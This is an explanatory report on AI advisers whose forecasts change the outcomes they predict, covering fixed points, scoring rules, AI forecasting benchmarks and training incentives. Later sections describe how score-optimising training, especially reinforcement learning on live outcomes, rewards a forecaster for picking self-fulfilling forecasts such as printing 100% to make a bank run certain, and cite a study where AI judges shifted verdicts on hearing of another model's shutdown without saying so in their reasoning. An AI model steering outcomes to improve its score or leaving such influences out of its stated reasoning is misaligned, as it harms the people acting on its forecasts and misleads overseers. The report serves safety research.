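# Which questions lead an AI adviser to model its own influence

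## How can an answer change the outcome it predicts?

An AI adviser is an AI system that people ask for forecasts or recommendations, which they may then act on. Its forecast can change the outcome it predicts when people's responses to it affect that outcome. For example, if a newspaper prints an AI system's forecast that a certain bank will probably suffer a run, some depositors will read it and withdraw their money. If enough of them do, the forecast will have helped cause a run. For many other questions, the answer has no effect on what happens. A forecast of a solar eclipse doesn't change the moon's orbit.

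Feedback is the effect of an answer on the outcome it predicts. A forecaster can predict an eclipse using astronomy alone, because the forecast doesn't affect the eclipse. To publish an accurate forecast of a bank run, a forecaster must also work out how depositors will react to the forecast, so it has to include its own answer among the causes it models.

Milder cases are common. A navigation service that names the fastest road away from a concert can fill that road with cars and slow it down (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). A prediction can also make itself more likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

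### Response functions and fixed points

The forecast p is a probability between 0 and 1, and the response function f(p) gives the chance of the event once people have read that forecast. The slope of f is how much that chance changes per unit change in p. For the eclipse, f(p) is the same whatever p is, so the slope is zero.

Suppose the bank's response function is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the newspaper's forecast of a run and f(p) is the resulting chance of one. If the newspaper prints a forecast of 0%, the chance of a run is still 20%, because the bank is in some trouble anyway. The slope of 0.5 means that every ten points on the forecast add five points to the chance of a run, so a forecast of 80% raises it to 60%. This forecast is self-fulfilling because it helps to bring about what it predicts, though it is inaccurate by 20 points. Some writers reserve the term for a forecast that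 causes itself to be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses it this way, citing the sociologist Robert Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies from the late 1940s. The broader sense is more useful for AI advisers, because an answer can do harm without coming exactly true.

When the slope is negative, a higher forecast makes the outcome less likely. Suppose health officials take more precautions when the forecast chance of an epidemic wave, p, is higher, so that the actual chance is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. If the forecast is 0%, nobody prepares and the chance of a wave is 90%. If a forecaster announces that 90%, the chance falls to 45%. Such a forecast is called self-defeating because it helps to prevent what it predicts, so it can look poor when judged only on accuracy, even if the warning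 was useful.

In each of these examples, exactly one forecast is still correct after people have read it. That forecast is 40% for the bank, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and 60% for the epidemic. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the response function, meaning that f(p) = p.

A forecaster who knows f can find the fixed point by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the outcome f gives for it. Starting from 90% in the epidemic example, the first correction gives 45%, the next 67.5%, then 56.25%, then about 62%. Each step halves the distance to 60%, because the slope of f has size one half. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem of Banach's to show that there is only one fixed point if the size of the slope stays below some limit smaller than 1. Steeper responses can have several, and a bank-run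 formula in the same paper has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. A newspaper could print any of the three and be correct, so accuracy alone does not settle which one it should print.

### When a correct forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative, widely read forecast would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought this distinguished predictions of social events in general from predictions of natural ones.

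Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, gave the formal reply in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. They found that a public prediction can still come true if the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

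Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing exercise. In a square, the forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting chance of the event runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The forecast equals the chance along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so any point where the response function meets this diagonal is a fixed point. The response function starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because no chance is below 0. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because no chance is above 1. A curve drawn from the first point to the second without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal.

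This is the intermediate value theorem applied to f(p) − p, which is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result. Both theorems prove only that a correct forecast exists. They do not show how to find one when nobody knows f, and the outcome may still be unwelcome.

There may be no correct forecast if the probability of the outcome can jump as the forecast changes. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it infections always spread. A forecast of 50% or less therefore makes many infections certain, and a higher forecast makes them impossible, so no forecast is correct. On a graph of the resulting probability, f(p),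 against the forecast, p, the line drops from 1 to 0 just after 50% and never meets the diagonal, where the two are equal.

How often this happens in practice depends on how sharp the threshold is and what the forecaster knows about it. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the officials' threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%. From the forecaster's standpoint, the chance of a wave then falls steadily from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%, and it equals the forecast at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues' definition of f allows for this by averaging over whatever the forecaster is unsure about. A crowd of depositors with different breaking points smooths the response in a similar way, so the hard case is a single decision-maker whose threshold the forecaster knows.

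Even there, a forecaster can partly solve the problem by randomising. In the Covid example, the forecaster could toss a coin each season and announce either 50% or 51%. The wave comes after every 50% and never after a 51%, so over many seasons it comes about half the time, and the forecasts average 50.5%. To anyone who does not separate 50% from 51%, the forecasts look well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of about 50% happen about 50% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves much more generally that a learning algorithm can find randomised forecasts that pass a collection of calibration tests, however abruptly outcomes respond to the forecasts. The algorithm does not need to know in advance how outcomes will respond.

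But such forecasts may be of very little use. Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can meet this type of calibration requirement and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The coin-tosser comes close to this, answering about 50% every season whether or not a wave follows.

Machine learning researchers took up the subject late. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the field of performative prediction with a framework in which using a predictive model changes the data it has to predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something by being spoken.

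### How the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

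A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% gives 0.25, which is worse. If the true chance is q and the report is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report gets the best expected score when the report doesn't affect the outcome, as is true of this rule.

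Plausible scoring formulas can reward exaggeration. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, considers a penalty equal to the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

All of this assumes that the report cannot change q. In a 1956 passage that Boeken and colleagues cite, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the party who commissions the forecast can influence the event. With feedback, q becomes f(p), so the second term of the formula, q(1 − q), also changes with the report. That term is smallest when the event is almost certain or almost impossible, so a forecaster can improve the expected grade by making the outcome easier to predict. The logarithmic score, another proper rule,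 also assumes that the report cannot change q. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this score, with its sign reversed, is the standard training objective of large language models.

### How good AI forecasters were in 2026

Morgenstern's argument was about forecasts that many people see and trust. While AI systems forecast badly, people had little reason to act on their predictions. That changed in 2026, when specialised AI forecasters matched the best human forecasters on standard questions.

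The best-known evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores AI systems on questions about events that have not yet happened. Half of the questions come from prediction platforms and half from data series such as economic statistics and share prices. The systems are compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from this group. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier in the year, Kučinskas and colleagues had extended the trend line to project parity in May 2027, give or take about a year.

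ForecastBench scores forecasts on an index derived from the Brier score, where answering 50% to every question earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (October 2026), Harford gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, both much closer to 50 than to 100. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general language models without special tuning score a little over 61.

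The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones. The institute adjusts for this difference statistically, but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although teams usually do better. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions.) There is also little human data on platform questions, of which the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted only 57 that had been resolved. Forecasters on these questions could see the current market price, and after correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found no entry, human or machine, that demonstrably beat it. Scores from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters' published index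 fell by 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts had not changed.

A live contest avoids the problem of the old human baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Individual humans took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. Together with ForecastBench, these results are good evidence that AI has reached parity but only weak evidence that it is superior.

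Some sceptics have also changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdrew a judgement from the previous year that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By then AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament. De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.

AI forecasts are becoming more widely available as well as more accurate. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If that is right, forecasts as good as those from today's specialised systems will soon be available to anyone with a chatbot, including people whose decisions shape the outcomes they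 ask about.

AI systems that match human forecasters on standard questions may not match them when a forecast affects its own outcome. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. A response function consists of answers to questions of this form, such as "if people read a forecast of 80%, how likely is the run?"

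## When does an AI take its own influence into account?

An AI adviser's answer can change an outcome even if the adviser never modelled the change. People discussing feedback often conflate three claims: that an answer has an effect, that the adviser models this effect when working out the answer, and that it chooses the answer because of the effect.

The bank with the response function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p shows the difference. Suppose the chance of a run is also 20% if the newspaper prints nothing. An adviser that looks only at the bank's finances forecasts 20%, but printing that figure raises the chance to 30%, an effect the adviser left out. An adviser that also models the depositors can forecast 40%, which stays correct after people read it. An adviser goes further if it chooses a forecast for its effect. This is easiest to see where several forecasts would be correct, such as 10%, 60%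 and 90%, and the adviser chooses 90% because of the run that would follow.

An AI system can influence people without modelling its own influence. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game in which an AI system predicted their choices, and they learned each prediction after the round. The system followed a fixed policy, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The rise could only have come from the players' choices drifting towards the predictions.

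In theory, a model can also predict the effects of its answers without choosing answers to bring those effects about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that forecasts what would follow from releasing each possible answer. The system treats the answer as set from outside, as an experimenter sets a dose, and so produces a response function that links each answer to its predicted consequences. Separate code then selects which answer to release, using explicit, audited criteria. The paper gives a formal argument and a list of requirements, but not a finished system.

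### Why historical data leaves the question open

Language models first learn by predicting text that already exists. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model's predictions never influenced that text, so training gives it no incentive to account for its influence. But the text also contains no cases where the model's prediction should have influenced events and did not, so training gives it no incentive to ignore its influence either.

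Two models could learn to forecast events, one counting its own answer among the causes and the other leaving it out. Asked about a bank run in 2008, they would give the same forecast, because no depositor in 2008 read either answer. They would score equally well on every historical example, and their forecasts would differ only when somebody publishes their answers. For the bank above, one would then forecast 40% and the other 20%.

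The training score therefore cannot show which rule a model has learned. That depends on how the model generalises to situations its training did not cover. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call a question-answering system consequence-aware if it takes the effects of its prediction into account and consequence-blind if it does not. They think complete consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

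Hubinger and colleagues note that the training text includes people reasoning about how others will react to their predictions. A model can copy this habit, which is one reason to expect it to have some awareness of its own influence. But modelling its own readers takes extra computation that doesn't improve its predictions on any historical example. Neither consideration seems decisive.

The argument is also weaker for newer models. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that training data can contain something like self-reference if a close predecessor of the model influenced that data. For example, recent news may include coverage of forecasts that earlier versions made and of what readers did next. Companies also train chatbots on more than historical text, and some of that training can directly reward a model for the effects of its output.

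### Learning from recorded forecasts

A model can learn how forecasts affect outcomes from records of past forecasts and what followed. This matters most for questions that an organisation asks repeatedly about similar cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or what a house will sell for. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when such records are enough to learn this effect.

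In the loan example, a lender charges higher interest to people rated as risky by its model, which makes them more likely to default. A new model trained only on applicants' details and repayments includes the effect of the old forecasts in its predictions without separating it out. When the lender switches to different forecasts, the new model makes extra errors. In the simple case where the effect is proportional to the forecast, these errors grow with the square of the effect's strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples them. The errors also grow as the new forecasts differ more from the old ones.

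The remedy is to record each forecast and give it to the new model as an input. The model is then trained to estimate the average outcome for an applicant with details x if the lender's forecast were set to ŷ. Its estimates across values of ŷ form a response function for each kind of applicant.

A lender's records often can't show whether its forecasts affected defaults. If the lender's formula always gives the same forecast for the same details, the records contain no similar applicants with different forecasts to compare. Suppose everyone with heavy debts received a high-risk forecast and many of them defaulted. The cause may have been their debts or the interest rates they were charged because of the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of such data can determine which it was.

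They find three situations in which the records do suffice:

- The lender's forecasts contain some randomness, so similar applicants receive different ones.
- The forecasts come in a few grades, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Applicants just either side of a cutoff are nearly alike but receive different grades.
- The lender's formula is more complicated than the process it predicts. If risk rises in a straight line with debt but the formula has a curve in it, a matching curve in the defaults must come from the forecasts.

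Without randomness, the method also needs the effect of the forecast to add to the effect of the applicant's details, not interact with it.

The method was tested on census income records with simulated feedback. In all three situations, a model that saw the old forecasts did as well as one trained under the new conditions. When the old forecasts were determined entirely by people's details, seeing them made the model worse. Because the feedback was simulated, the tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real lenders' data may not satisfy those assumptions.

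One of those assumptions is that a forecast about one person doesn't affect anybody else. The method therefore doesn't apply to bank runs, where each depositor's best move depends on what the others do. News archives also pose the lender's problem. Analysts publish gloomy forecasts about banks that are already in trouble, so a language model can seldom infer from old news how much the forecasts added to that trouble.

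### When the question names a reaction

The most direct way to get an AI to consider its own influence is for the user's question to mention the people who will read the answer. To answer "If we publish an 80% chance of a run, how many depositors will leave?", the AI has to estimate how depositors would respond to that particular forecast. In "The board will cancel the launch if you put its chances below half. Will it go ahead?", the user says that the board's decision depends on the AI's answer. A model needs some knowledge of depositors or boards to handle these questions, but it doesn't need a concept of itself.

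The closest experiment tested choices rather than forecasts. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 60 minutes if the copies split evenly and nearly 100 if almost all took the same road. A daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before. In some runs, the researchers added a one-sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the named road might become congested.

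Without the warning, 54% of the copies followed the tip on an average day, and the typical trip took 64 minutes. With it, 4% followed the tip, and the typical trip took 95 minutes. On a day when 47 copies crowded onto one road, any one of them could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched roads. The researchers coded the stated reasons from one run, and 89% of them mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

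A single sentence was enough to make the copies consider other people's reactions, but they got those reactions wrong. They avoided the tip as if the other drivers would follow it, when the others were avoiding it too. An AI adviser that overestimates its influence can likewise do worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the bank's true response function is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.1p. An adviser that ignores its influence prints 20%, and the actual chance is 22%. One that believes the slope is 0.7 prints 67%, and the actual chance is about 27%.

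The warning's effect varied by model. It cut tip-following from 26% to 13% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% in Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lengthened trips by only three to five minutes. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, it followed the tip 21% to 26% of the time despite the warning. The newer GPT-6 Luna, reasoning at its default setting, avoided the tipped road even without the warning. Every prompt in the study asked the copies to consider how others might react, so this result doesn't show that newer models anticipate reactions unprompted. In all-human groups that received the tip and the warning, people followed the tip 51% of the time and trips averaged about 62 minutes.

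No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to run the equivalent test on forecasts. Researchers would ask a model the same question twice, telling it once that nobody will see the answer and once that the people concerned will read it, and then check whether the forecast moves in the right direction and by the right amount. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the influence of published forecasts among the field's risks and open problems.

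Two finance studies come close to testing whether an AI takes its own influence into account. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, gave three models anonymised data from two boom-and-bust periods and asked whether the stock market would rise or fall the next month. Some prompts added the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that prices and investors' beliefs keep changing each other. Adding the theory to prompts that already contained prices and earnings raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52.8% to 59.0% with five years of history, but lowered it from 54.2% to 50.7% with three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy hardly changed in either case. Each figure comes from 144 months, so its standard error is about four points and these differences are weak evidence. The theory also concerned investors in general. Park did not test a prompt that describes the forecaster itself as a participant,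 leaving that for future work.

In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score the mood of each business. One version of the prompt added a sentence telling the model that its score would later help to predict stock returns. The sentence changed the scores, although the intended use should make no difference to a company's mood. For months before the model's knowledge cutoff, buying the top-scoring fifth of companies and selling the bottom fifth returned 1.55% a month with the added sentence and 1.07% without it. After the cutoff, the two versions performed almost identically. The sentence had apparently tilted the scores towards patterns in returns that the model had absorbed in training.

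Even without the sentence, an earlier exchange about whether sentiment predicts returns influenced the scores nearly as much. This suggests that a user who mentions a plan early in a conversation may affect a forecast requested much later. But using a score to predict a price is different from moving the price, so the study shows that models respond to the purpose of a question, not that they take their own influence into account.

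### When the visible working mentions readers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in doing so they may consider who will read the answer even when the question doesn't ask about it. They are most likely to do this when the request reveals a large or powerful readership, for example by asking for "a forecast for tomorrow's front page" or for advice to a finance minister. Without such clues, a chatbot usually can't tell a central banker from a student, so it may overlook readers who matter or allow for some who don't exist.

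If a model's written reasoning discusses how readers will react, that is fairly good evidence that the model represented the reaction, but the lack of such discussion is much weaker evidence that it did not. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to label responses from other models as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added a sentence telling the judge that low scores would lead to the other model's retraining or shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. In the largest shift, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1%. A keyword search of its 4,560 pieces of written reasoning under these conditions found no mention of the consequences.

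That shift was the largest of 72 comparisons, and most were much smaller. The verdicts also don't seem to come from careful reasoning about consequences. The researchers expected the prospect of release to millions of users to make judges stricter, but it mostly made them more lenient. Still, information about a verdict's consequences changed the verdict without appearing in the judges' written reasoning, and the same could happen with a forecast.

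### When the forecast world contains AI advisers

A question about a share price a year from now, or the result of a distant election, can involve AI influence without mentioning it, because investors and voters will consult AI systems in the meantime. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an accurate prediction of such a world has to include people querying predictive models, perhaps even the one making the prediction. To forecast what people will do, the model must then predict what their AI advisers will tell them, and those advisers may be making similar predictions about one another. The model might stop after a few rounds of this, or start from some assumption about what advisers typically say. Hubinger and colleagues do not consider either shortcut necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows what the starting assumption would be.

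A model can account for its own influence in this way without any concept of itself. Suppose it has learned that a newspaper regularly prints forecasts from some AI system and that these forecasts nearly always come true, but it doesn't know that it is that system. Asked about the bank, it drafts a story in which the newspaper prints 20%. Depositors react, and the chance of a run rises to 30%. The printed forecast would then be wrong, which is implausible for this system, so the model revises the figure to 30%. It keeps revising until it reaches the fixed point of 40%, which it gives as its answer. Removing the model's knowledge of itself would not have prevented this, because the calculation needed only a belief in a reliable forecaster.

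To find a fixed point, a model needs to keep revising its story until the parts agree. If it writes the story only once, from beginning to end, the printed forecast may not match the outcome. No experiment so far appears to show a language model finding a fixed point through this kind of revision.

Two systems can produce the same result together, even if neither takes its own influence into account. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each own a system that forecasts semiconductor prices as if nobody will read its forecast, but adjusts for people reading the other system's forecast. The only pair of forecasts that needs no further adjustment is a fixed point.

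Asking the same question repeatedly may also be enough. If a newspaper asks for a new forecast every week and the model reads coverage of the previous one, each forecast takes into account the reaction to the one before. The published forecasts for the bank could rise from 20% to 30% to 35% without the model ever considering how people will respond to the forecast it is about to give.

### How well models predict their own answers

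Some questions require a model to predict its own answers to other people. If thousands of drivers ask the same chatbot for the fastest road, or thousands of savers ask it which share to buy, the right answer for each person depends on the answers it gives the others.

Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour on traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The average correlation was only 0.04 when the models answered abstract questions about themselves, and 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions. The average behaviour of other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

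Special training helps, but researchers disagree about why. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. The experimenters concluded that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Critics replied that a model is better at predicting models that resemble it, and that it resembles itself most. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also casts doubt on privileged access. In the tests it examined, a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model's own reports.

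Better self-prediction alone would not have prevented the jam in the road experiment. If every copy had predicted that the others would avoid the tipped road, every copy would have taken it, and the jam would have moved there. Identical advisers with identical information need some way to give different answers. If each copy had tossed a coin, the average trip would have taken 60.8 minutes.

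## What makes an AI choose an answer for its effect, and can training prevent it?

An AI adviser that accounts for its forecast's effect on the outcome can still report its best estimate. Whether it does depends largely on what its training rewarded. Developers of forecasting systems usually reward accuracy, but when people act on a forecast, a system can be accurate either by predicting the outcome well or by making the outcome easier to predict.

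### How an accuracy score can favour a bank run

For the bank with three correct forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues use the response function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

At 10%, 60% and 90%, one of the brackets is zero, so f(p) = p and the forecast is correct. The paper gives the formula and these fixed points. The scores below were calculated from the formula for this report, using the expected Brier score, (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), where lower is better.

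| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast that the bank has a 10% chance of failing gets the same Brier score as a forecast of 90%, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The score measures only the gap between forecast and outcome, so it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank safer.

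To get the best possible score, a forecaster would print 100% instead of either figure. That forecast is wrong by 5.4 points, which adds only 0.003 to the score, but the extra alarm makes a run more certain, which cuts the second term of the formula from 0.090 to 0.051. The best forecast on the calm side is about 3%, which is also wrong by about five points and gets a worse score of 0.078.

Changing to the logarithmic score helps only a little. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 100% if the bank survives, so the forecaster has to stay slightly below 100%. With the same response function, its best forecast is about 97%, and the chance of a run is then about 94%.

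Optimising the score favours forecasts of certainty, which can sometimes lead to a better outcome. For the simpler bank in the first section, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 40%. The expected Brier score is 0.2 + 0.1p, so a forecast of 0% scores best. That forecast lowers the chance of a run to 20%, which helps protect the bank, but it hides the remaining risk from the people who asked.

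In the epidemic example, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the correct forecast is 60% and the best-scoring one is 57.5%. A forecaster who slightly understates the danger leads officials to prepare a little less, which makes the wave slightly more predictable. The score improves very little, from 0.2400 to 0.2388 (lower is better).

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

These examples follow a general rule. If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, a very small change to it must leave the expected score unchanged. For the Brier score, calculus turns that condition into

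p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function at p. The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if the slope is zero at that point or the forecast happens to be 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a much broader version. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest report gets the best expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome), there is a response function with a single correct forecast under which an incorrect forecast scores better. The slope of this function is below 1, so a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability. They also show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is correct is zero, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. An operator therefore can't assume a question is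 safe just because it has only one correct answer and that answer is harmless.

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the paper's bound on the error is half the steepest slope. The error is therefore at most 5 percentage points if the slope never exceeds 0.1, and 25 points if it never exceeds 0.5. For the logarithmic score, the bound is about 0.22 times the steepest slope, or about 2 and 11 points for the same two limits. The distance from the forecast to the fixed point can be larger than the error, because the outcome's probability moves part of the way with the forecast. For slopes below 1, the bound on that distance is the bound on the error divided by one minus the steepest slope.

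The paper tests these limits with simulated response functions. For yes-or-no questions with straight-line responses, the worst errors reached the bound at every slope up to 0.5. At steeper slopes the errors shrank again, because almost any forecast is then nearly self-fulfilling.

For questions with five possible outcomes, the researchers drew 1,000 random linear responses and dropped 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the other 948, the best-scoring forecast missed the true probabilities by 0.100 on average. The miss is the square root of the summed squared errors, so a forecast that overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven misses by about 0.100. A quarter of the misses were larger than 0.138. The size of the miss correlated more strongly with how far the correct forecast was from an even spread across the five outcomes (0.41) than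 with the strength of the feedback (0.31).

The simulation assumes a forecaster that has the exact response function and optimizes only its score. It also draws the responses at random, so we can't infer much from the average miss about real questions, many of which have almost no feedback.

### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Let G(p) be the expected grade for forecasting p when the true chance is p, with higher grades better. Its slope, g, measures what a forecaster gains by shifting the outcome, and the slope of g, written g′, measures how heavily the rule penalizes inaccuracy. At the best-scoring forecast, the error is f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p). For the Brier score, the ratio g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, as above. Oesterheld and colleagues choose an exponential curve, g(p) = e^(Kp), for which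 the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error negligible.

This guarantee requires a rule that penalizes equal errors very differently depending on the probability. To keep errors within one point when the slope is up to 0.5, K must be 50. The rule then penalizes a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as much as an equal error near 50%. A model trained on such grades might become careful about some probabilities and careless about others. The paper proves that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the guarantee tightens.

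The repaired rule still favours some correct forecasts over others. The exponential version favours the highest fixed point, and its mirror image favours the lowest. For the bank with three correct forecasts, these are roughly 90% and roughly 10%, so whoever picks the rule is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, between a run and a calm week.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on how steep the response is. When feedback is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee is still proportional to that limit. A forecast for a yes-or-no question can only move up or down, while a forecast for a three-candidate election can also shift probability from one candidate to another. The proof constructs a case where such a shift reduces the forecaster's expected score only slightly, but the voters' reaction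 to it makes the result more predictable.

Other proposals include scoring two forecasters against each other and grading only answers that nobody read.

### What different kinds of training reward

All of this describes a forecaster that searches every possible forecast for the best score. Training doesn't always produce such a forecaster, because some training methods don't account for a forecast's effect even when it has one.

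In the usual method, the model forecasts 90%, the run happens or doesn't, and the training program calculates how a slightly higher forecast would have changed the score *if the outcome had stayed the same*. It then adjusts the model accordingly. The calculation leaves out the extra depositors whom a higher forecast would have scared. On average, the adjustments move the forecast towards f(p), and they cancel out at a fixed point, where f(p) = p.

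Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The model sometimes forecasts 90% and sometimes 100%, and training makes the better-graded forecast more common. Each grade comes from an outcome that the forecast itself helped to produce, so 100% gets the better average score, 0.054 against 0.090 for 90% (lower is better). Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both methods use the same score, but only reinforcement learning rewards influence.

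| Training | How the forecast's effect enters | Result for the bank with three correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, on questions already settled | There is no effect | No pressure towards any outcome |
| Repeated retraining on live outcomes, each taken as given | The effect is real, but the update ignores it | 10% or 90%, depending on the start |
| Trial and error on live grades | The grade includes it | 100%, if the trials range widely enough |
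| Keeping the version with the best live record | The comparison includes it | The best-scoring forecast among the versions, which is 100% if any version prints it |

Questions settled before the model could affect them are the safest to train on. The slope is zero for every one, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty, even when the model learns by trial and error. But the supply is limited. The events must have happened after the model's training text ends, or the model may remember the answer. Earlier versions of the model must also not have influenced them. As the previous section explained, a model can do perfectly on settled questions whether or not it counts its own answer among the causes of events. Training on them removes the reward for steering, but doesn't determine what the model will do once people start reading its answers.

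### Retraining on what happened after release

Many organisations publish predictions and then retrain on the outcomes. For the bank with three correct forecasts, suppose the first forecast is 50% and each new forecast equals the frequency of bank runs that followed the previous forecast. The forecasts go from 50% to 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and settle at 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the next is 71.8%, and the forecasts climb to 90%. The correct forecast of 60% is unstable because any small departure from it grows.

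Retraining of this sort doesn't favour bank runs, but it can still end in one because of where it started, and an accidental run harms depositors as much as any other. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider this safer than maximising the score, because the forecasts are honest and nothing selects the fixed point to serve a goal.

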